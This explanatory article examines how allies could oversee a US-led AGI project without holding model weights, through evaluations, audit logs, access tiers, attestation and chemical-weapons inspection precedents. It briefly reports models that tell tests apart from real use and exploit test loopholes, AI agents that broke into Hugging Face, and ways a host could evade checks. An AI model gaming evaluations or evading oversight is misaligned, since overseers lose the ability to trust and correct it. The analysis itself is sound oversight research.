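# Allied oversight of a US-led AGI project without access to model weights

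## What allied oversight without model weights means

Under allied oversight of an AGI project, officials from friendly countries check work that one country runs and controls. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive area. The United States would be the host state, with the project on its territory and its government keeping the secrets. Allied governments would appoint reviewers to look at test results, decisions about how the project uses its systems, or records of what its staff and machines have done, but the reviewers would never hold a copy of an AI model.

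A US-led AGI project is still hypothetical. Private companies do the leading American work, and Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no national government running a frontier effort. But in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

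### What the host guards

An AI model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust those numbers to improve the network's outputs. The final values are the model weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rival state that stole the resulting weights could wipe out years of technological lead.

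Control is the other reason to guard the weights. A developer that keeps a model on its own machines and gives users access through an interface can monitor them, revoke their access, repair safeguards and shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these controls over a copy held by someone else. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the safety training from the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Other researchers did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on new examples, but there the developer can detect the attempt and revoke access.

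Algorithmic secrets are the training methods, code and know-how used to produce a model. A thief could use them to train powerful models with fewer resources, or to reach abilities that other developers lack. Yet security for these secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

Keeping reviewers away from the weights is easier than keeping training methods secret, because a set of weights is a very large file that nobody can memorise, while a training method may fit into a few sentences. An engineer may give away more by explaining to a visitor why a test score jumped than the visitor could have copied.

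### The problem from both sides

Allied countries would live with the consequences of a system they could not inspect. A model could slip out of its operators' control, or it could be used to harm them deliberately. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that other states may fear that a country with its own project would use advanced AI to undermine their security, sovereignty and prosperity. In the nuclear precedent, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States then shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Allies also cannot assume that access will last, as Britain learned in 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the White House told two American developers to hold back new models and later relented.

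For the United States, every added reviewer is a possible source of leaks. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy on the Manhattan Project. But several of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding allies would have stopped only some of the leaks.

How much risk a reviewer adds depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows it independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on. If a thousand people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and adding twenty allied reviewers raises that to 64 per cent. If only thirty people know it, the same twenty reviewers raise the chance from 3 per cent to nearly 5. Real risks are neither equal nor independent, and a reviewer who reports home also exposes the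 secret to anyone who has broken into the home government's networks. Still, the calculation shows why a host could freely show reviewers what most of its staff know but restrict access to the few things that only a small team knows.

The project's own security matters too. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, at which a firm could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. At such a company, foreign officials would be far from the weakest point in its security. Belfield also notes that the US already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, which suggests that their governments can meet strict secrecy standards when both sides want them to.

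### What allies could see and what they could do

The host could open three things to allied reviewers without handing over weights: evaluations, deployment decisions and audit logs.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The most important ones for safety check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

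External deployment makes a model available to customers or other agencies, while internal deployment is use inside the project before any release, or without one. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that internal deployment matters because thieves could steal a model that only the project's staff use, its developers could misuse it, or it could speed up AI research until people can no longer follow what is happening. Some of these dangers could arise before training ends. An ally with a say only over release would get that say late, and might never get it, since Bostrom expects that a host government may keep the best systems off the market for national security reasons.

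An audit log is a record of who did what with a system and when, kept so that others can check it. In an AGI project it might show when a training run began, which account opened the weights file and which AI agents received new permissions. Logs can also be designed to reveal very little. Belfield describes usage reports from large data centres in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. Belfield proposes the reports for a government checking companies in its own country, but an ally could use the same method.

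Allied reviewers can have information about a decision without having power over it. Suppose the project plans to let a new model write and run code across its own computers. Under a power to be informed, reviewers learn of the plan and the test results behind it, but can only object. Under a power to test, they put their own questions to the model, so the host no longer chooses all the evidence. A power to delay lets them stop the plan for a set period, such as thirty days, while American staff answer questions or run further tests, but the host still makes the final decision. Under a power to refuse, the plan cannot go ahead without allied consent.

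None of the proposals discussed here sorts allied rights in quite this way, and the powers do not fit all three objects equally well. Reviewers can receive logs and test them, for instance by picking random entries and asking for the evidence behind each, but nobody can refuse a log entry, because it records something that has already happened.

Reviewers can also have one of these powers without the others. Those who are only informed may see a disaster coming and be unable to slow it. Conversely, to deter the United States from seizing an AGI company, Bostrom suggests giving each of a group of countries a cryptographic key, with American data centres running only as long as enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. The foreign governments would have a strong power to refuse, but they would learn nothing from the keys about what the data centres were computing.

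### Between exclusion and partnership

At one end of the range, allies get nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a centralised American project comes close to this, although it focuses on safety rather than on allies. Reports of dangerous capabilities go to the project's board, named officials in the US executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team, but not to foreign governments.

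At the other end, the allies own and run the project together. Bostrom discusses a "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory, which a group of Western allies might share. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research group Forethought, belongs near this end too, as does the group's "Intelsat for AGI", which borrows from the satellite consortium. Joint ownership would give foreign staff daily contact with the project's secrets, and Bostrom thinks preventing theft could be daunting even if only allied countries took part.

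Under oversight without weights, the host keeps the model, the methods and the final say over most decisions, while the allies receive defined rights to inspect the project and perhaps to object. This makes sense for the host only if it gets something it wants in return, such as money, components, legitimacy or an ally's willingness to give up a rival project.

### Belfield's US-led partnership

Belfield gives the fullest account of why Washington might accept that trade. Under the proposed US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI, the United States, its allies and private companies would pool money and resources to train the largest models. Belfield estimated that a training run cost $10 million to $100 million in 2024 and would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held, with the computing cluster costing roughly ten times as much as the run. Allies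 could share these costs, and they also have resources the project needs, above all the chip-making industries of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The partnership would begin with a pilot in which participating states agree on funding and a site, order the next generation of chips, build a cluster and train one model under strict testing. A successful pilot would justify a larger cluster, and private and national projects could later join. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, digital and personnel security.

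Belfield argues that consensus, one vote per state and voting by financial contribution could all cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. More likely, Washington would decide and would notify or consult its partners, who would have no explicit decision rights. They could still influence the project by negotiating terms before joining, complaining or threatening to leave. The threat to leave is strongest at the start, when the project still needs allied money and chips, and weakens once the cluster is built in the United States. Belfield calls an allied project without the United States very much a second-best alternative, and notes that East Asian allies depend on Washington for their defence.

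The plan also leaves open who would hold the weights. Partners might use the model through a central interface, which would keep the weights in American hands, or the project might send the weights to licensed bodies in each country. Only the interface option is compatible with oversight without access to the weights. Belfield does foresee risk assessments before each training run and evaluations before, during and after it, which allied reviewers could use. Belfield even suggests showing redacted results to adversaries to reassure them. If a version exists that is safe for adversaries to read, a fuller one for allies should be possible.

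Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one, placing it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The claim that having several decision-makers makes a project safer depends on the partners having some real influence, which being notified and consulted may not give them.

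### Shares instead of inspection

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more AGI companies, probably American, would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals. In the illustrative version, a single country might own up to 20 per cent. Ordinary shares would carry one vote each, and other classes would carry ten or a thousand. Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the classes with more votes. The US government would regulate the company, could block a dangerous product and could insist on vetting technical staff.

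The reasoning is that property law and corporate governance already exist and have survived many disputes, whereas a new international body would take years to build. Foreign elites with money in the company would also have less reason to sabotage it.

Bostrom lists six ways other governments could exert influence. They could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home, sue in American courts if it is a public benefit corporation that neglects its mission, apply diplomatic pressure, invoke any international agreement or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory. Inspection is not on the list, though an agreement could add it. Without it, a shareholder that cannot examine the evidence itself has to judge safety from what the company reports. Allied shareholders could have even less influence and information than this, because, as Bostrom notes, Washington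 can restrict the voting rights and information access of foreign investors in defence firms. Bostrom's governance model also conflicts with the host's desire for secrecy, because he suggests placing some data centres, and perhaps the weights, abroad to make it harder for the host to seize them.

### A design assembled from parts

An access tier sets what a reviewer may see, ask for or run. Few authors have fully specified a tiered system of allied oversight, so a designer mostly has to build one from parts made for other purposes. Toh and Jain set out tiers for users of AI: broad access to limited models for learning, registered access for research, and recorded access for vetted organisations to the most capable systems. They treat auditors as a separate class whose access spans the upper two tiers, and propose that bodies such as national AI safety institutes administer the scheme. They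 do not specify what an auditor from another country may see.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. A board with legal authority from Congress could then approve or block the next step. Allied reviewers could receive the same reports, but a foreign veto over the board would need a legal basis that the proposal does not provide.

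There is already a precedent for the power to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, receives advanced models for testing before release under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes. Chemical weapons inspectors also use managed access, which lets the inspected party hide sensitive items as long as it shows compliance by other means. Combining these practices raises new questions, beginning with who settles a dispute when an allied reviewer asks for something the host says is secret.

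## Deciding what allies must be able to check, and what each check reveals

Disputes over access are easier to settle when both sides have agreed beforehand what the reviewer is trying to confirm. If an ally asks to see everything about a model's safety, the host cannot tell which documents matter and has reason to refuse them all. With a narrower question, such as whether a specific model underwent a specific test before a certain date, the two sides can look for the smallest piece of evidence that answers it.

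An ally would mostly want to confirm five claims: that the project tested a model before using it, that the model in use is the one it tested, that the people the project names approved the use based on the evidence it cites, that nobody is using the model against allies, and that the project has no undeclared model. No published proposal discussed here pairs these claims with evidence for allied reviewers, so the pairing in the table is an inference from work on AI audits and arms control. The table mentions hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single number in a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

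| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Secret the evidence exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The project tested the model before use | A dated test report, and a sample of tests that reviewers watch or repeat | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail |
| The model in use is the one tested | Matching hashes, taken on machines the host cannot quietly alter | How often the project changes its models |
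| The stated people approved it on the stated evidence | A signed decision that includes a hash of the evidence file, and interviews | Who decides, who objected and what use they had in mind |
| Nobody is using the model against allies | Records of what every running copy is doing, or an agreed answer drawn from them | Intelligence targets and military plans |
| No undeclared model exists | An account of all large computing sites and their work, and protected whistleblowers | Total computing power and the classified work that uses it |

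### Why weaker evidence falls short

A developer's own report is the easiest evidence of testing to obtain, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such reports give very little confidence on their own. An inspector who watches the tests or repeats some of them can provide stronger evidence. The test questions need protection as well as the results, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that would keep the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, and give both sides only the result.

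A model's name is poor evidence that the project is still using the model it tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examines a label that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the system that produced them. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 labels from six model names, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name, including dated names that OpenAI documents as fixed versions, returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and no label covered more than 19 per cent of a name's replies. New hardware or software can also change the label, so these results do not show that OpenAI swapped any weights, but an outsider relying on the label could not have told whether it had.

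Ristea and Mavroudis suggest attestation as a remedy. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip, which signs each output with a key tied to the exact weights and settings. A reviewer can check the signature without seeing the weights. But the method does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system, as a host state might well do. Scher and Thiergart also doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government.

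A signature on an approval proves little if nobody knows what the signer had read. If the decision record includes a hash of the evidence file, reviewers can check later that the host has not swapped the file. Interviews are still necessary because a project may have a good procedure and ignore it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors compare release checklists and decision records with what staff say happens in practice.

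Testing a model cannot show that nobody is using it against allies, because a hospital and a hacking unit can use the same model. According to Scher and Thiergart, verifying a rule about use requires knowing of every running copy and knowing that each one has the agreed monitoring. They think outsiders could notice some economic and military uses but might miss cyber operations, which are among the uses allies have most reason to fear. If the host used its records to give only a yes-or-no answer about whether such uses had occurred, it would hide most details. But if the host answers "no" every month and then declines to answer, the ally has probably learned of an operation. Reviewers may have to settle for a weaker claim, such as that the host has a rule against such uses and that its own inspectors enforce it.

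The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how much a state's declarations can leave out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people and ran from 1973 to 1991, although the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons. The treaty relied on self-reporting, and Western governments learned the programme's scale from two defectors.

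An auditor can look for hidden work by comparing the total computation an AI project declares with what its chips could have done. But training often repeats operations to save memory, so an honest declaration can be too low. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared at 10^25 operations could have taken 1.5 × 10^25, leaving a third of the work undeclared for innocent reasons. A project that was cheating could give the same explanation for a hidden run.

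### Five access tiers

The host could supply evidence at five access tiers, defined by how close reviewers come to the model. The nearest published scheme is Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, designed for independent auditors of AI companies, which range from a few weeks of testing through an interface to continuous verification meant to rule out serious deception. Those levels are based on how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion, but what reviewers can access matters more to a host worried about its secrets.

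Under the documents and summaries tier, the host sends allies test reports, safety arguments and decision records, deleting whatever it chooses. This can begin at once, without giving foreign officials access to the model. A host that lies in writing also risks embarrassment if a whistleblower later releases the original documents. Stopping at this tier is reasonable for low-risk models, or when an ally mainly wants early notice of new developments. But the arrangement depends on the host's honesty, much as the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its members'.

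Reviewers can put their own questions to a model on the host's servers without receiving the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends black-box access with little extra information for minor updates and low-risk models, and deeper access for releases with a large jump in ability. An ally mainly worried about dangerous capabilities could rely on this testing alone, since it would provide independent evidence with only a moderate burden on the host.

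Testing cannot easily show whether a developer is returning genuine answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that returned a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. A detector given only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many queries were used. It improved when it was also given the classifiers' internal values.

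A host can share some of those values during a test without handing over the weights. The same study tested detectors for lies by four large language models, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Without internal values, 3,000 examples gave a score of 0.90. With values from one internal layer, 100 examples gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a host may be able to share one layer and withhold the rest. But even with full access, the average score fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the detectors' training data.

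Reviewers with on-site log access sit in a room at the facility and search records that they cannot take away. The records can cover prompts, the actions of AI agents and changes to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this grey-box access, which is typical for a company that runs another firm's model, while an outside regulator usually gets only inputs and outputs. Logs can provide evidence of approvals and uses, which testing cannot, and the host can mask names and targets. These are reasons to stop at this tier, but reviewers would be relying on logs that the host writes.

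Supervised inspection inside the facility lets escorted reviewers choose machines to examine, and watch and interview staff. It is the most access allies can have without taking the weights, and the only tier at which they can compare the records with the equipment. An on-site visit can still be very limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An ally offered similar terms might learn more from good access to the logs.

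The design excludes the tier of access in which allies hold the weights. With their own copy, allies could test the model without limit and study its internals at home, but they would learn nothing more about who approved it, how the United States uses it or whether another model exists. Excluding this tier therefore mainly limits how deeply allies can test the model.

### The transparency that reassures also exposes

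Closer access to the AI model reassures allies but exposes more of the host's secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this tension to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons. It considers one state that could arm secretly and another that wants assurance that it will not. A deal would spare both the cost of an arms race, but it must be transparent enough to reassure the second state without revealing so much that it endangers the first.

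The transparency requirement is that cheating must not pay. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not succeeded. Let S be the most that the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw from a cheat, G the gain from having armed, and k the cost of trying. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay when

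(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side contains λ because success also reveals the cheating. If λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1, monitoring has to catch at least 22 per cent of unfinished efforts in each period when G is 40, and at least 67 per cent when G is 80.

The security requirement limits how much monitoring a deal can include. Inspectors who enter a base to look for banned weapons also learn its layout and its shortages. If monitoring reveals too much, the inspecting state gains more by using the information than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state will refuse to open up. A deal is possible only when this limit is at or above the minimum monitoring that transparency requires. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection exposed no other secrets, some level of monitoring would always be enough.

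Arms inspections failed most clearly in Iraq after 1991. The security office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected his life, so inspecting one exposed the other. The United States, which was trying to overthrow him, read his obstruction as proof that he still had weapons. Washington and Moscow had solved a similar problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They dropped an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, and at one production site they accepted a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

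The severity of the trade-off depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. An AGI project could also run the models that allies can review on separate machines from its classified work, though reviewers would then need some assurance about that work.

### Daley's feedback loop

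Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks improvements in AI make this trade-off worse. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. A training cluster is large and visible, like the missile silos that satellites could count, but it may also serve companies and spies, much as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. Daley takes the comparison between silos and biotechnology from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023).

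A monitored country that fears what others could infer from its data restricts what it hands over, which makes the other side less sure that the country is complying. Politicians and officials who have to approve the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the country's original fear. Better AI helps monitors detect a forbidden training run, but it also helps them infer more from the same records. A series of brief reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring notices, and someone could reanalyse the stored reports years later with stronger AI.

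More technical skill would not by itself settle the argument, because how much doubt to accept is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

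Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means using technical controls and institutional rules to separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else. The inspected country should be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Designers would test in advance how much information leaks when monitors ask repeatedly or combine answers with other data. Daley expects this to slow the loop but not stop it, and calls it conjecture that filtering could work against a hostile state. The work on minimal disclosure that Daley cites covers only six bounded tasks.

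The form of the answer to an allied check could depend on how easily the host can filter out sensitive information. Reviewers who receive the hash of the running model every day learn whenever the project changes it, but they would miss most changes if they learned only whether the model is on an agreed list of tested models. The host can keep a copy of every answer sent. Nuclear inspectors have built devices that limit what they reveal in a similar way, but reviewers would still have to check that the list is accurate.

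### How much of this applies between allies

Coe and Vaynman wrote about adversaries, and their security requirement is looser between allies. Britain will not attack an American data centre, so giving it a list of sites is less risky for the United States than giving China the same list.

Allies still have some reasons to keep secrets from each other. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed arms inspections partly because they would show France how weak British forces were. Britain had guaranteed French security under the Locarno treaty, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting the guarantee. An American project might likewise hide a failed safety test or poor security to keep its partners' confidence, especially if they were funding the project. Allies may also be commercial rivals, and their reviewers can still leak information.

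Allies also differ from adversaries in what they can do about cheating. In the formula above, S is what the host would lose if caught. If λ is 0.1, G is 80 and k is 1, and allies can withdraw benefits worth only 5, the condition fails even when monitoring detects every violation. Applying the formula this way goes beyond Coe and Vaynman's cases, but it matches Belfield's worry that allies lose leverage once the computing cluster is in the US.

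Daley's loop probably runs more slowly among allies, because the host worries less about what they might infer. It could still start if, for example, members of Congress cited a leak to demand less access while allied parliaments cited masked records to demand more. Daley also notes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to accept monitoring, and an alliance with the monitors would not change that.

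### One claim at every tier

The claim that the model in use is the one tested illustrates how much each tier adds. The table's entries are inferences from the methods above.

| Tier | What reviewers learn | What the host exposes | What doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and summaries | The host's statement that it tested and deployed a named version | Dates, model names and selected results | The name may cover a changed model |
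| Testing on the host's servers | Whether the model answers as it did in the earlier test | Abilities, weaknesses and answers that others could use to imitate the model | The host could tune a new version to pass the expected questions, or run another version elsewhere |
| Reading logs on site | Whether the recorded hashes match | The schedule of changes and perhaps the number of copies | The logs may be false or incomplete |
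| Supervised inspection inside the facility | Whether hashes match on machines the reviewers choose | Equipment, layout and security arrangements | The host may have undeclared machines, or change the model after the visit |
| Holding the weights | Everything about their own copy | The model itself | The host may be running something else |

As the bottom row shows, giving allies the weights would not settle this claim, because they would still have to go back to the host's machines to compare hashes.

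Inspecting a sample can remove much of the doubt that logs leave. Suppose the host runs 200 copies of the model and has replaced ten with an untested version. Reviewers who check 20 copies at random have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one replacement. Three independent visits raise that to 96 per cent, provided the replacements stay in place and the reviewers, not the host, choose which copies to check.

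## Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

Arms control has a detailed precedent for letting foreign inspectors choose what to examine inside a site full of national secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, including undeclared military bases and factories. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A Director-General runs its staff, and an Executive Council of 41 member states handles suspicions of cheating.

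### From the request to the gate

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes in full as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure. A state that suspects another of cheating sends a request to both the Director-General and the Executive Council. The request identifies the country, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of site, the rule that may have been broken, the information behind the suspicion, and an observer who will watch the inspection for the requesting state. That state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive, which leaves less time to hide evidence.

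The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Members who stay away or abstain in effect support the inspection, as Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, points out in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The inspected state has no right to refuse.

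The requesting state also draws the boundary of the site on a map. It must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can accept this perimeter or propose a larger one that contains it. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection. It gives two motives for proposing a larger perimeter, which are to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings in the early stages and to give a cheating state more places to hide anything removed from suspect buildings. If the talks fail, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final, but inspectors must still get access to the area in the original request within 108 hours of arriving in the country.

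Evidence could leave the site during those hours. The inspected state therefore has to record departing vehicles, although Tucker reports that the OPCW finds this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring. They log and film traffic, check departing vehicles and take air, soil and waste water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide. They may not search staff or private cars. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, and the inspectors could concentrate only on tankers and lorries carrying drums.

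| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour |
| Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after the request |
| Inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
| Inspected state starts recording exits | 12 hours after the team's arrival |
| Inspected state accepts the perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
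| Team reaches the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| Inspected state's perimeter becomes final if there is no agreement | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| Team gets access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to its office |
| Draft and final reports | 480 and 720 hours (20 and 30 days) after the inspection |

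Inspectors can get into a site much faster if the state has already declared it. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing and discussion of the plan may then take no more than three hours, so inspectors could be inside after 27 hours instead of 108. Allies could gain the same advantage if the United States listed the AGI project's sites and their boundaries when it signed the agreement.

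### What the inspected state may hide

At the site, the team receives a map and a briefing. During the briefing, the inspected state can name the equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The team then writes a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. The inspected state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitution. It may protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a violation.

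The treaty gives examples of the protective measures it permits. The inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. It may ask inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings at random, and may apply the same method to rooms and their contents. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

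In return for these rights, the inspected state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it withholds is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The state only has to try, so inspectors may still leave without an answer. But their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so every other government can see if the state was evasive.

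Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods, must not look for unrelated information and must discard anything that turns out to be irrelevant. The inspected state sees the draft report and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential material that does not concern chemical weapons, but OPCW staff decide whether to do so.

Inspectors gather facts and leave the judgement to governments. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) traces this division to the treaty's design. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, explains that someone must first turn the legal question of compliance into technical questions that inspectors can answer. The Executive Council then decides what the answers mean. Allied reviewers could work the same way. For example, they could report that the hash of a running model did not match that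 of the tested model, and leave their governments to decide whether this was a breach or a clerical error.

### The observer

The treaty bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team. An observer represents the requesting state. The observer is the closest match to an allied official at an AGI project, because both work for a government with a stake in the findings.

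The observer arrives at the same point of entry as the team and can go to the perimeter, but may enter the site only as far as the inspected state permits. Throughout the visit, the observer can communicate with the requesting state's embassy, and the team must share its findings as it goes. The observer can make recommendations, but the team decides how much weight to give them. According to Tucker, an observer may also give the team intelligence in confidence, and the final report should omit it.

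Observers can be a security problem because, unlike inspectors, they are not obliged to protect sensitive information. In a British practice inspection, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of secrets to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The workshop summary concludes that an observer should see enough to certify that the inspectors were thorough and professional. An inspected state may refuse the observer altogether, but the inspection report will record the refusal.

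Allied oversight of an AGI project might have no neutral inspectors, since every reviewer would probably come from an interested government. The allies could still separate inspectors from observers by forming a joint inspection team whose members owe their duty of secrecy to the team and report only agreed findings. Each government could then send an observer who checks how the team works but sees fewer secrets than the team does.

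### What practice inspections found

Britain held trial inspections at its own government facilities to learn how to protect national security and intelligence. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that the main lesson was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the access is limited and the site is carefully prepared. Walker also advised hosts to find the right answer to a question rather than give an incomplete one, and to be fully open where they had no specific secret to protect. However, inspection teams became suspicious when a facility seemed too helpful.

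These trials are good evidence that a prepared host can protect its secrets, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch cheating, because the hosts were friendly governments testing their own procedures. Tucker notes that trials in eight countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, all used teams of about ten, while a large military or industrial site could need many more inspectors. Britain has also run practice inspections with the OPCW, according to the UK National Authority's guide for firms that may receive inspectors, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

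Language barriers and poor briefings limited what inspectors learned. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. Companies gave some of the best briefings during routine visits, while some of the worst came at American military sites, where staff tended to make them as uninformative as possible. An AGI project under American national security rules might well give similarly uninformative briefings.

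Protecting confidential information also made sample analysis less useful. Inspectors could realistically collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site in 84 hours, and special software could hide part of each result. At the strictest of its five settings, the software reported only whether a chemical from the treaty's most dangerous category was present. The analyst could not tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine was working. The software also ignored chemicals missing from the treaty's lists, so a new nerve agent would have gone unnoticed on site. Tucker recommends dropping the software and running the full analysis in front of representatives of the inspected state.

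Random selection also had limits. In the workshop's fictional case, inspectors could enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, so if one room held the evidence, a random choice had a one in three chance of including it. Some participants thought the method was wrong for a laboratory, because it works best for places that look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several would have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms to examine closely.

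Workshop participants expected that a state with filled chemical weapons in a building would almost certainly keep inspectors out, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. Inspectors could realistically hope to find at most a "whiff of cordite", and finding nothing would not prove the state innocent.

### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

The Director-General reported in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. Members had instead asked for missions designed for each case, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain.

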